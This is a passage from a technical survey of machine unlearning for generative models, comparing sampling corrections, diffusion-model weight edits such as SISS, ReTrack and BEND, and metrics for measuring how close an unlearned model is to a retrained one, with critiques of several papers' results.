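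Dine and Furon (2026) take a similar view in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning*. They treat the correction as a shift in the model's log-probabilities, multiplied by an adjustable strength. A strength of 1 is right when the classifier is perfect, and a strength of 2 is equivalent to squaring the classifier's output. They infer that Block and colleagues needed tempering because their method fixed the strength at 1, and give a procedure for choosing the strength.

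In their own experiments, they deleted photographs of aeroplanes from image classifiers. With a deliberately poor estimate of the correction, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the retrained model on the deleted images was 2.69 at a strength of 1 and 0.33 at 2.38, the strength their procedure chose. With an accurate estimate, a strength of 1 was about as good as any other. However, sharpening can distort the correction where some of the nearby data are retained. If half are retained, the right factor is 0.5, but squaring it gives 0.25.

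### Results on fictitious authors

Block and colleagues tried Temper-Then-Tilt on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors. The goal was to make the language model Llama 3.1 8B forget 5% or 10% of the authors. The original model stays frozen. For each next token, the classifier averages the model's internal representations of the text so far, compresses the average to 20 numbers and uses them to compute a probability of "retained" for every token in the vocabulary. The method multiplies the tempered token probabilities by these probabilities, so it does not need to discard any draws.

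The table compares the method at T = 2.5 with the original model and three of the ten baselines. SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimization (NPO). ULD trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its scores from the original model's. Forget quality is the p-value of a test of whether a model differs from the retrained model on the forget set, so higher is better. Figures for the unlearning methods are averages over five runs. Each cell gives the result for 5% deletion, then for 10%.

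| Method | Forget quality | Word overlap | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.000 | 0.948 | 0.637 |
| Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.914 / 0.671 | 0.900 / 0.899 | 0.612 / 0.612 |
| NPO | 0.793 / 0.185 | 0.713 / 0.521 | 0.631 / 0.493 |
| SimNPO | 0.745 / 0.536 | 0.786 / 0.840 | 0.653 / 0.662 |
| ULD | 0.169 / 0.012 | 0.944 / 0.944 | 0.644 / 0.642 |

Temper-Then-Tilt had the highest forget quality at both sizes. The best baseline was NPO at 5% and SimNPO at 10%. Temper-Then-Tilt also varied less between runs than SimNPO, whose forget quality at 10% ranged from 0.003 to 0.967. Among the methods with competitive forget quality, it had the highest word overlap with the reference answers on questions about retained authors, real authors and general facts.

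It trailed three baselines at 5% and five at 10% on model utility, TOFU's standard measure, which combines word overlap with the probabilities that the model gives to correct answers. Block and colleagues consider this measure unreliable because a model's score can rise above the original model's with no improvement in the answers.

This argument has some merit, but the probabilities also show damage. For questions about retained authors, the average probability of the correct answer, scaled to a single token, fell from 0.991 to 0.415 at 5% deletion. At these per-token probabilities, the chance of sampling a particular ten-token answer falls from about 91% to 0.015%. A retrained model has seen the same retained answers as the original, so its probabilities should also be near 0.99. Temper-Then-Tilt therefore moves far from the retrained distribution on data it is supposed to leave alone.

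This hardly shows up in word overlap because the test uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Tempering alone never changes which token that is. With the classifier g included, the token that maximises p^(1/T) · g also maximises p · g^T, so under greedy decoding tempering gives the same text as sharpening the classifier. Work in this field often relies on greedy decoding, and *Leak@$k$* (2025) warns that this can also hide deleted answers that appear under repeated sampling.

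The results depend heavily on the temperature. At 5% deletion, forget quality was 0.000 at T = 1, 0.008 at T = 1.5, 0.586 at T = 2, 0.914 at T = 2.5 and 0.458 at T = 3. Block and colleagues chose the settings for all methods by forget quality on two of the five runs. Computing forget quality requires a retrained model, so a provider who wants to avoid retraining could not choose T this way. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from deletion, because tempering alone brings the probabilities of right and wrong answers closer together, and forget quality depends on how those probabilities compare. Running the test with tempering but no classifier would help separate the two effects.

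The classifier saves a lot of computation. It has 2.65 million trainable parameters, compared with 41.9 million for ULD and 8.03 billion for the baselines that fine-tune the whole model.

| Training time | 5% deletion | 10% deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Temper-Then-Tilt, standard code | 216 s | 431 s |
| Temper-Then-Tilt, with stored representations | 5.12 s | 7.39 s |
| ULD | 63.7 s | 121 s |
| SimNPO | 456 s | 904 s |
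| NPO | 1,270 s | 1,140 s |

The times in the second row leave out the single pass through the model that computes the representations.

### From densities to tokens

The theorems are about continuous densities with no prompt, while a language model chooses from a finite list of tokens after each prompt. The main difference is in the peak, because a density can be 1,000 or a million but a probability is at most 1. The large peaks that motivate the theory therefore cannot occur in a distribution over tokens. With a forget share of 0.01 and an excess risk of 0.001, the bound for the untempered model would limit Forget Error to 0.045, however strongly the model had memorised an answer. Taking a root doesn't help either, because it makes a number between 0 and 1 larger, as when the square root of 0.25 gives 0.5. The full bound has other factors, so this doesn't prove that tempering is harmful.

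A simpler mechanism may explain the result on TOFU. Suppose the original model gives a memorised token a probability of 99% and an alternative 1%, and the classifier weights them by 0.05 and 1. After the correction, the memorised token still has a probability of 83%. When the model is this confident, even a fairly good classifier can't lower the token's probability enough. Tempering the original model at T = 2.5 before the correction reduces the result to 24%. But tempering also lowers a retained token from 99% to 86%, and further if several alternatives share the remaining 1%.

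Tempering each token is also different from tempering whole texts, which is what the theorems describe. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves this for temperatures below 1, which sharpen a distribution. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the difference to the renormalisation after each token. We can see it at T = 2 in the earlier example of six copies of "red car", three of "red bus" and one of "blue car":

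| | "red car" | "red bus" | "blue car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Tempering whole texts | 0.473 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Tempering each token | 0.439 | 0.311 | 0.250 |

If "blue car" is the text to delete, tempering each token leaves the classifier with more to remove than tempering whole texts does. Tempering whole texts favours "red" here because two different words can follow it. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, show that the gap between the two methods depends on how varied the possible continuations of each token are. They prove this for exponents above 1, but the same algebra works for 1/T, with the direction reversed. To temper whole texts exactly, a language model would have to take into account every possible continuation at every step.

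Small errors also add up over a text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions over texts is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so an average of 0.001 per token becomes 0.1 over 100 tokens.

### What if the model has not learned the true mixture?

Block and colleagues assume throughout that the original model has learned the true mixture p. Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays show a rare implant, and half of these are in the forget set. A perfect classifier gives such images a 0.5 probability of being "retained". If the original model produces them 2% of the time, the correction reduces this to about 1%, as in the retained data. But if the model has memorised some of them and produces them 6% of the time, the correction reduces this only to about 3%. Memorisation here causes the bias that Kong and Alfeld acknowledged in their own correction.

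This matters most for memorised examples, because the model gives them more probability than their share of the data. If nothing in the retain set resembles them, a perfect classifier removes them whatever the model has learned. But *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) found, in experiments with one type of neural density model, that highly memorised examples are not necessarily outliers. Some probably resemble retained examples, as the X-rays do here, and in those cases even a perfect classifier should let many samples through.

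The forget share can be uncertain. Providers often train the classifier on all the deleted examples but only some of the retained ones, which makes the deleted data look more common than they were. Block and colleagues derive a formula that corrects for this, but it requires the true γ. In the TOFU experiment, the deleted authors make up 5% or 10% of the fine-tuning data but a tiny part of everything Llama was trained on, and it isn't obvious which share describes the mixture the model has learned.

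## Editing the weights of a generative model

A provider can also edit the model's weights instead of correcting its samples. Much of the work on this concerns diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to predict the random noise added to its training images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

A noisy version of an image x is z = a·x + b·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and the numbers a and b set the noise level. The loss on an image is the squared difference between the model's predicted noise and ε, averaged over noise levels and random draws of ε.

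### Subtracting the forget set from the loss

Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025), in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, start from the fact that the training loss is an average over images. Suppose there are n training images and k of them have to go. Write L_D, L_R and L_F for the average loss on the full training set, the retain set and the forget set. The total loss on all images is the total on the retained images plus the total on the deleted ones:

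n · L_D = (n − k) · L_R + k · L_F

Solving for the retain-set loss gives

L_R = n/(n − k) · L_D − k/(n − k) · L_F

For example, if ten images have an average loss of 0.10 and the one to be deleted has a loss of 0.01, the other nine have an average loss of 0.11. This is the same subtraction that gave the retain density in the mixture formula, with k/n as the forget share.

Minimising the right-hand side is retraining when it starts from random weights and fine-tuning on the retained images when it starts from the original weights. The identity therefore keeps the same goal but splits it into a term that preserves the model and a term that raises the loss on the deleted images.

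### Why the two obvious methods fail

Fine-tuning on the retained images moves the model toward the right goal, but very slowly. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReTrack* that this training uses only noisy versions of retained images, and hardly any of these land near a deleted image, where the network's predictions need to change. In Alberti and colleagues' tests on celebrity faces, 60 steps of this fine-tuning did not reduce the model's ability to reconstruct a deleted face.

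Gradient ascent on the forget set quickly changes the predictions near the deleted images, but the squared error it increases has no upper limit, so the predicted noise can keep growing. The model uses the same weights for all images, so its predictions for the retained images soon go wrong too. In the tests on faces, gradient ascent removed nearly all similarity to the deleted face, but the model's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 30 to 334 (lower is better).

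### One noisy image for both terms

Alberti and colleagues' method, SISS (subtracted importance sampled scores), computes both terms of the identity from a single noisy image z. Computing them separately requires two passes through the network, one for a noisy version of a training image x and one for a noisy version of a deleted image y.

It picks x or y with equal probability and adds noise to get z. The network predicts the noise in z once. SISS then compares this prediction with the noise that would turn x into z, which is (z − a·x)/b, and with the noise that would turn y into z, which is (z − a·y)/b. Importance sampling corrects for having drawn z from a mixture. Writing q(z|x) for the density of z when it comes from x, the weights on the two comparisons are

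q(z|x) / [½ q(z|x) + ½ q(z|y)]  and  q(z|y) / [½ q(z|x) + ½ q(z|y)]

Suppose each image is a single number, with x = 0 and y = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a is 1, and the sampled z is 0.5. The weights are 1.995 for x and 0.005 for y, so this draw trains almost only the preserving term. At higher noise levels, z could plausibly have come from either image, so it trains both terms. No weight can exceed 2, which keeps the training stable.

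The estimates are correct on average for any mixture, not just an equal one. But when Alberti and colleagues always drew z from x, SISS behaved like fine-tuning on the retained images, and when they always drew it from y, SISS behaved like gradient ascent. They suspect that the estimates vary too much at these two extremes. If z always comes from x, the forget term depends on extremely rare draws that land near y, and a short run will probably contain none.

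### The extra weight on the forget term

With the weights from the identity, SISS would only be another way to compute the fine-tuning loss. Alberti and colleagues therefore multiply the forget term by 1 + s, where s is positive. The loss becomes

L_R − s · k/(n − k) · L_F

The retrained model minimises L_R alone, so SISS no longer has the same goal as retraining.

The size of the difference depends on the noisy image. Suppose that at some noisy image, the best noise prediction is 0 for the retained data and 1 for the deleted data. A retrained model should predict 0. If the subtracted term has half the weight of the retain term there, the best prediction under the SISS loss is −1, which is as far below 0 as the deleted data's value is above it. If the subtracted term has more weight than the retain term, the loss has no minimum there. This can easily happen close to a deleted image, where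 noisy retained images are very rare.

Alberti and colleagues run SISS for a limited number of steps and adjust s throughout, so that the forget term's gradient is about a tenth as long as the preserving term's. They prove that, with small enough steps, the retain-set loss still falls. This protects image quality, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved the forget term will make the model forget. The result also doesn't rule out overshooting, because the retain-set loss depends very little on predictions near a deleted image.

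### The T-shirt test

Alberti and colleagues compared SISS with a retrained model in one experiment. They trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits and a picture of a T-shirt, which made up about 1% of the data. The task was to make the model unlearn the shirt. They drew 30,720 images from each model and counted the shirts. They also computed the shirt's negative log-likelihood, which can be calculated for a diffusion model by following the denoising path. A higher value means the model assigns the shirt a lower likelihood. The figures are averages over five runs.

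| Model | Training steps | Shirts among samples | Negative log-likelihood of the shirt | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117,500 | 0.74% | 1.00 | 9.6 |
| Retrained | 117,500 | 0% | 6.17 | 9.6 |
| Fine-tuned on retained images | 300 | 0.04% | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| SISS | 300 | 0% | 8.09 | 9.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 | not measurable | 15.79 | 1.3 |

SISS removed the shirt from the samples in about 390 times fewer steps than retraining. Fine-tuning also removed most of the shirts but hardly changed the shirt's likelihood.

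Alberti and colleagues call SISS a Pareto improvement over the retrained model, meaning that it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. But in their table SISS has worse image quality, with an Inception Score of 9.2 compared with 9.6 for the retrained model. They also assume that a higher negative log-likelihood is always better. If the goal is to match the retrained model, the right value is 6.17, and SISS overshoots it. Retraining raised the value by 5.17 and SISS raised it by 7.09, which is 37% more.

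Overshooting can reveal what a provider deleted. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a language model that had unlearned facts through negative preference optimization. On multiple-choice questions about those facts, when the model assigned an extremely low probability to one of the options, that option was often the correct answer, so an attacker could recover the fact by picking it.

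The result of SISS depends on the number of steps. When Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same original model but only 50 steps, the shirt's negative log-likelihood was 4.53, and 0.05% of samples still showed the shirt. The settings and measurements differ somewhat between the two papers, but a run of intermediate length might well match the retrained model. However, a provider would need the retrained model's value to know when to stop.

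### Faces and memorised photographs

In a harder test, Alberti and colleagues used a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, and deleted six faces in separate runs of 60 steps. To measure how much the model retained, they added a moderate amount of noise to a deleted photograph and used the model to remove the noise. They then compared the result with the original using SSCD, a copy-detection score that is higher for closer copies.

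| Model | Similarity to the deleted face (SSCD) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| Fine-tuned on retained images | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| SISS | 0.36 | 25.1 |
| SISS with two separate passes | 0.32 | 20.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 334.3 |

SISS clearly changes how the model reconstructs the deleted face without damaging image quality. But the table doesn't include a retrained model, so we cannot tell whether 0.36 is the right similarity. The noisy photograph still contains a lot of information about the face, and a model never trained on it might reconstruct the face more closely than SISS does. The better FID probably comes from the extra training, since removing one face out of 30,000 should hardly change it.

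Alberti and colleagues also tested SISS on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, using 45 prompts that made it reproduce particular training images. They lacked a suitable retain set for each prompt, so they altered the prompt slightly to get more varied results and generated 128 images. The copies served as the forget set and the rest as the retain set. SISS succeeded on almost 90% of the altered prompts, where success meant no copies among 16 samples and acceptable image quality throughout the run.

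This shows that SISS can stop a large model from copying an image, but the target is now the original model's own output with the copies removed, rather than a model retrained on real data. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) states the goal for text-to-image models more carefully: after a deletion, the model should still produce suitable images for a prompt if the retained data support the concepts in it.

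### Redirecting the model to similar images

ReTrack, a method by Shi and colleagues, removes the influence of deleted images without gradient ascent. It adds noise to a deleted image and trains the network to remove the noise as if the noisy image had come from one of the deleted image's ten nearest neighbours in the retain set. Each neighbour is weighted in proportion to the probability density of getting the noisy image from it. A second term in the loss fine-tunes the model on retained images to protect image quality.

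Shi and colleagues state that their forgetting loss, before they limit it to ten neighbours, is equivalent to the fine-tuning loss. But their proof uses the same symbol for two different densities, that of noisy retained images and that of noisy deleted images. The two losses still have the same best prediction at any given noisy image, which is a weaker claim, so a perfectly flexible network would end up the same under either. The difference is that ReTrack trains on the noisy images where the predictions need to change.

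In the T-shirt test, after 50 steps of ReTrack, none of 50,000 samples contained the shirt, and its negative log-likelihood had risen to 8.28. The comparison again included no retrained model, but 8.28 is well above the 6.17 that Alberti and colleagues measured for their retrained model. Having the same best prediction as retraining evidently doesn't guarantee a similar model. A perfectly flexible network would reproduce only the retained images, whereas a real retrained network generalises to places where it had no training data. ReTrack trains the network in those places, which may explain the higher value.

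In *BEND*, Leghettas and Püschel (2026) found that on Stable Diffusion, ReTrack usually redirects the model to a single image rather than a blend of several. Stable Diffusion represents each image by 16,384 numbers, so even similar images are far apart, and each neighbour's weight in the blend falls exponentially with its squared distance from the deleted image. If two neighbours have squared distances of 10,000 and 12,000, and signal and noise are equally strong, the nearer one's weight is larger by a factor with hundreds of digits.

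That nearest neighbour is often a near-copy. Its average similarity to the memorised image was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for all the retained images. In 10 of 48 cases it exceeded 0.5, the level at which earlier research had found significant copying. BEND instead redirects the model to the average of all the retained images for the prompt. Because that average is blurry, BEND uses a loss that mostly ignores fine detail, so the model can still produce sharp images.

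The table shows results for the 48 memorised images. The quality score, CLIP-IQA, is a model-based rating of how good an image looks, regardless of the prompt.

| Method | Models trained | Similarity to the memorised image | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.770 | 0.792 |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 48 | 0.396 | 0.700 |
| Gradient ascent | 48 | 0.015 | 0.319 |
| SISS | 48 | 0.223 | 0.638 |
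| ReTrack | 48 | 0.120 | 0.685 |
| BEND | 1 | 0.084 | 0.811 |

BEND looks best here, although its images fit the prompts less well than the original model's. But it may not be the closest to retraining. If the training data contain near-copies that nobody has asked to delete, a retrained model might go on producing them, as Leghettas and Püschel acknowledge. Redirecting the model to a near-copy could then be closer to retraining, even though it protects the owner of the deleted image less.

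### Do deleted images stay deleted?

A provider that receives many deletion requests has to edit the same model repeatedly. Alberti and colleagues deleted 50 faces in a row with SISS and found that image quality remained good. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the faces deleted earlier came back.

In one experiment, 300 faces were deleted from the CelebA-HQ model one after another, and a face counted as forgotten if its similarity score was below 0.7. Of the faces that were forgotten right after their own deletion, 7.9% had returned by the end of the sequence with SISS and 49.8% with ReTrack. The model had not been shown these faces again, so the later edits alone brought them back.

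Faces were more likely to return if the model could still easily remove noise from a slightly altered version of the photograph. Kim and colleagues therefore modified SISS to find the altered version that the model denoises best and apply the forget term to it. This reduced the share of returning faces to 3.1%. Retraining on the remaining data after each request would avoid the problem, because the new model would not inherit any traces that a later update could revive.

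### Editing without the retain set

SISS and ReTrack both need retained images, which a provider may no longer have. Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, use only the forget set and information about the original weights. They treat the weights w as uncertain and apply Bayes' rule:

P(w | R) ∝ P(w | D) / P(F | w)

So weights are plausible after the deletion if they were plausible given all the data and don't make the deleted data too likely. Panda and colleagues approximate P(w | D) with a separate Gaussian for each weight. The resulting loss rewards errors on the deleted images and penalises each weight for moving away from its original value, with a larger penalty for weights that the training data determine more precisely.

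The Gaussians have to replace all the information the provider would have got from the retain set, and Radić and colleagues' example of the largest number in a dataset shows why this cannot work in general. Another weakness of the derivation is that Panda and colleagues want to minimise the divergence between their approximation and the distribution of retrained weights, but they derive their loss from a lower bound on that divergence. Reducing a lower bound does not necessarily reduce the divergence itself.

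In their experiments they deleted whole classes rather than single images, and the results depended heavily on when they stopped. For a model of handwritten digits, one epoch removed 75% of the 1s, with an FID of 14. After five epochs, all the 1s were gone but the FID had reached 219. A single epoch of fine-tuning on the retained digits removed 90% of the 1s with an FID of 6, so a provider that still has the retained data should probably use them. (Fine-tuning works better here than for single faces, perhaps because an entire class is missing from the new training data.)

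### Relearning from the model's own outputs

If a model trains repeatedly on its own samples, it gradually loses rare outputs, an effect known as model collapse. Scholten and colleagues use this effect for deletion. The three-bin histogram shows how it works. After we delete the observation in bin C, nine observations remain, six in A and three in B. We add nine samples from the current model, fit a new histogram to all 18, and repeat. On average, the probabilities develop as follows:

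| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| After one round | 0.633 | 0.317 | 0.050 |
| After two rounds | 0.650 | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| Retrained model | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 |

Each round halves the average probability of C, and once a round contains no sample from C, C never appears again. The other two bins approach the retrained values on average, but they keep fluctuating because each round uses new random samples.

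Scholten and colleagues adapt the procedure to language models, but their version loses this connection with retraining. For each question about the deleted data, the model produces several answers, which score higher the less wording they share with the original model's answer. The procedure picks one at random, favouring high scores, and trains the model on it, along with questions and answers from the retain set. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the model's answers eventually reach the highest possible score. But a retrained model might give an answer that resembles the original one.

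On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, this method removed more of the deleted answers than the baselines did at a similar level of usefulness. The new answers were often invented facts, gibberish or statements that no information was available. Scholten and colleagues also made one comparison with a model trained only on the retain set. On unrelated text, their method kept the probabilities of words from the deleted answers close to that model's on average, while negative preference optimization lowered them by an average of 0.12. They say it is still an open question whether their model is closer to a retrained one overall.

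### Separate diffusion models for separate shards

SISA's voting doesn't work for generative models, but diffusion models allow another way to combine shards. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, train a separate model on each shard and combine the models' predictions at every denoising step. Each model predicts the score, which is the direction in which its density rises most steeply. For a noisy image z, the score of the whole mixture is

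score(z) = w₁(z) · score₁(z) + … + w_m(z) · score_m(z)

where m is the number of shards and each weight is the probability that z came from that shard. If one shard contains birds and another contains cars, both get similar weights while the image is mostly noise. Once a beak begins to appear, nearly all the weight moves to the model trained on birds. The formula is exact if each model has learned its own shard perfectly.

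Deleting an image works as in SISA, and the provider deletes a whole shard by dropping the model trained on it. With eight shards, the average FID on three sets of photographs was 6.54, compared with 5.93 for a single model. The weights used to combine the models' predictions matter a lot, since averaging all eight equally gave an FID of 19.20.

Golatkar and colleagues describe the deletion as perfect, but this depends on how the provider obtains the weights. In some experiments, the classifier that estimates them is a neural network trained on images from all the shards, including any the provider later deletes. For exact unlearning, the provider would have to retrain the classifier as well. The guarantee also doesn't cover the images used for pre-training, as with SISA's pre-trained networks.

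### Weight edits compared with sampling corrections

The methods differ in the compute and data they require and in what they guarantee. The table also shows what protection each method offers if outsiders obtain the weights.

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Data needed | Protection if the weights are released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Training a ratio estimator, then extra draws for every sample | Close to retraining if the learner and the ratio are accurate | Forget and retain sets | None |
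| SISS and ReTrack | Usually tens or hundreds of steps | No bound on the distance from retraining | Forget set and retained images | Partial |
| Variational unlearning | A few epochs on the forget set | No bound on the distance from retraining | Forget set and estimates of each weight's uncertainty | Partial |
| Relearning on own outputs | Repeated sampling and training | Answers move away from the original ones, under ideal conditions | Questions about the deleted data, and retained examples | Partial |
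| Sharded diffusion models | Retraining one shard, then running several models for every sample | Exact, if the provider also retrains the classifier | The rest of the affected shard, plus the other shards for the classifier | Full for the deleted data |

Weight edits take less computation than rejection sampling when a model produces many images, because rejection sampling keeps discarding draws, while a model edited with SISS generates images as quickly as before. BEND falls in between in computation, because it needs about 35 hours on one graphics processor to find a suitable loss. The provider can reuse that loss for other deletions, and removing all 48 images took less than an hour.

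The guarantees for rejection sampling are weak at realistic sample sizes, but they concern the distance to the retrained model. SISS has no such guarantee. It is presented as the first method to unlearn data "with theoretical guarantees", but its proofs concern the value of the retain-set loss.

SISS also has to process the deleted images again to remove them, and Alberti and colleagues warn that this may not satisfy the law when the data are copyrighted. The same objection applies to a ratio estimator trained on the forget set. With sharding, the provider only needs to know which shard contained the image.

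A sampling correction is useless if a provider wants to publish the weights. Of the methods here, only sharding removes all influence of the deleted data. The other edits change the weights, so switching off a filter can't undo them. But faces that return after unrelated edits must have left traces in the weights, and someone with a copy can train the model further. Kim and colleagues cite research on recovering removed content this way, including by fine-tuning on unrelated prompts.

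## Measuring the distance to a retrained model

SISS, ReTrack and similar weight edits come with no proven limit on how far the edited model is from a retrained one, so researchers have to measure that distance. The main measures differ in what they fail to detect and in how many retrained models they require.

| Measure | What it can miss | Retrained models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | Different weights can produce the same behaviour | One for a strongly convex loss; rarely informative for deep networks |
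| Accuracy on deleted, retained and test data | Changes in confidence, and errors that cancel out | One at least, several to see the normal spread |
| Distribution of outputs | Traces in the weights, and behaviour on untested inputs | 3 to 100 in the experiments below |
| Membership inference | Damage that affects all data equally | None for the simplest test, four to hundreds for stricter ones |

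### Weights and predictions

If a model has a strongly convex loss, retraining can end at only one set of weights, and the distance to those weights is easy to interpret. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change any output, so two retrained networks can have very different weights and behave almost identically. The (ε, δ) definition compares whole distributions of models, and a distribution over weights has millions or billions of dimensions. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to compare outputs instead.

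Accuracy is the simplest output to compare, but it can hide a failed deletion. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) deleted a random 1% of the training images from a classifier for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They tested several methods, including Bad Teacher, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent network on the deleted images.

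| Model | Accuracy, retained | Accuracy, deleted | Accuracy, test | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.99% | 99.96% | 61.2% | 87.8% |
| Retrained | 99.99% | 61.5% | 60.9% | 49.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 99.99% | 63.7% | 60.6% | 25.0% |

Bad Teacher nearly matches retraining in accuracy. The last column is the probability that a membership test gives a random deleted image a higher score than a random image the model never trained on. A value of 50% means the test does no better than chance. At 25%, the test ranks the deleted image lower three times out of four, so an attacker who reverses the ranking is right 75% of the time.

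Averages also hide errors that cancel out. If the retrained model gets one deleted image right and another wrong, an unlearned model that does the reverse has the same accuracy on the two images. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images during a run of SCRUB, a popular unlearning method, and found that the model's outputs approached those of the retrained model at different times for different images. Many outputs then moved past the retrained model's, so no single stopping point suited all the images.

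### Distributions of outputs

To catch such errors, Georgiev and colleagues compare 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, one image at a time. For each model they record the margin, which measures how highly the model scores the correct label relative to the others. They calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of margins, which they call KLoM. If both sets are Gaussian with the same spread and their means are one standard deviation apart, KLoM is 0.5. They report the value at the 95th percentile of images as well as the average, because a few bad failures among many easy images may barely change the average.

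Few researchers have enough compute to retrain 100 models for every forget set. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) used 30 and sorted the margins into ten bins, which makes the estimates rougher.

For language models, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, propose a measure called FADE. They draw 100 answers to each question from both models and compute

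FADE = average of ln(p_R/p_U) over the retrained model's answers + average of ln(p_U/p_R) over the unlearned model's answers

where p_R and p_U are the probabilities that the retrained and the unlearned model give to an answer. The first term is large if the unlearned model hardly ever gives the retrained model's answers. The second is large if the unlearned model produces refusals or gibberish that the retrained model wouldn't. As a baseline, they compute FADE between retrained models with three different seeds.

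### Membership inference

A standard membership test classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This needs no retrained model, but it mistakes easy examples for training examples. Suppose an ordinary cat photograph has a loss of 0.01 whether or not the model trained on it, while a mislabelled photograph has a loss of 3 without training and 0.5 with it. With a threshold of 0.2, the test classifies every such cat photograph as training data and misses the mislabelled photograph even when the model trained on it.

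Stricter tests assess each example separately. U-LiRA, which Georgiev and colleagues call the strongest existing test for supervised models, estimates how models behave on a particular example after unlearning and how they behave on examples they never saw. It then selects whichever of these two cases makes the observed output more likely. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) report in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that such tests can require hundreds of extra models. Mirlach and colleagues use a version that needs less computation, which compares the model's confidence in the correct label with the average confidence of four models trained on the retain set.

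A classifier that guesses at random passes all these tests, because it treats deleted and unseen images alike. KLoM would give this classifier a poor score, because its margins are very different from a retrained model's.

### The spread between retrained models

Retraining with another random seed gives another model, and the differences can be large. Cho and colleagues asked three retrained language models about the profession of a fictitious author's father, which none of them had seen. The probability of the answer "a professional videographer" was about 30% for one model, 6% for the second and 0.2% for the third. An unlearned model could differ from the first by a factor of 100 and still be within the normal range. (The five they tested were well outside it. The closest gave that answer less than once in a million times.)

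The original model depends on a seed too. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning Using Only a Single Training Seed*, note that researchers commonly train one original model and run an unlearning method on it several times. They compared two designs for five methods:

- one original model, with eleven unlearning runs that used different seeds
- eleven original models trained with different seeds, with one unlearning run each

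The models were ResNet-18 image classifiers, and the task was to delete whole classes or subclasses from CIFAR-100 and from CIFAR-20, which groups the same 100 classes into 20. The two designs gave clearly different results for accuracy on the retained and deleted images, especially for SSD and LFSSD. These two methods are deterministic, so eleven runs from one original model all give the same result. When the runs started from eleven original models, the results of SSD and LFSSD varied more than those of the other methods.

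The total variance of a score Z, with S as the training seed, splits into two parts:

var(Z) = var(average of Z given S) + average of var(Z given S)

The usual design cannot measure the first part. It estimates the second from a single training seed, which may be unusually variable, so it can also overstate the spread. Lanyon and colleagues tried only one instance of each design per dataset, so their experiment shows that the usual design can mislead, but not how far off it typically is.

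Eleven seeds give a much better estimate of the standard deviation across runs than three. If results are roughly Gaussian, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate with three runs, from 0.7 to 1.75 times with eleven, and from 0.88 to 1.16 times with 100.

### A deletion test for density models

Kong and Alfeld designed a test for a model that is known to be either the original or the retrained one, when the tester can only draw samples. The null hypothesis H₀ is that the samples come from the original density p. The alternative H₁ is that they come from the retrained density p′. For m samples y₁, …, y_m, the test statistic is

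LR = (1/m) · Σᵢ ln(p′(yᵢ) / p(yᵢ))

A sample contributes a positive amount if the retrained model is more likely to produce it. On average, the statistic is negative under H₀ and positive under H₁. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects the deletion more often.

In the earlier histogram with counts of 6, 3 and 1, deleting one observation from the second bin makes the logarithm of the density ratio 0.105 in the first and third bins and −0.300 in the second. The statistic averages −0.016 for the original model and +0.015 for the retrained one. With 100 samples its standard deviation is almost 0.02, so the test often mistakes one model for the other. With 1,000 samples the standard deviation is about 0.006, so the two averages are more than five standard deviations apart.

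A GAN doesn't provide values for either density. Retraining doesn't help, because the retrained generator produces more samples but no value for p′(y). Kong and Alfeld therefore reuse the estimated density ratio from their sampling correction. If the logarithm of this estimate is within ε of its true value everywhere, the statistic is also within ε of its true value. In the histogram, an error of 0.02 could make the original model look retrained.

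(There are tests that need no densities. Maximum mean discrepancy, which Kong and Alfeld discuss in an appendix, compares how similar samples are within each set and between the sets. But it lacks the guarantee of being the most powerful test.)

The GAN experiment computed the statistic on 1,000 samples from the original model and on 1,000 from a retrained one, and repeated this 100 times. In most cases the two groups of 100 values were clearly separate. But the deletions were large. Removing 30% of the even digits from MNIST lowers their share of a 1,000-image sample by more than five standard deviations, so counting even digits could detect this deletion.

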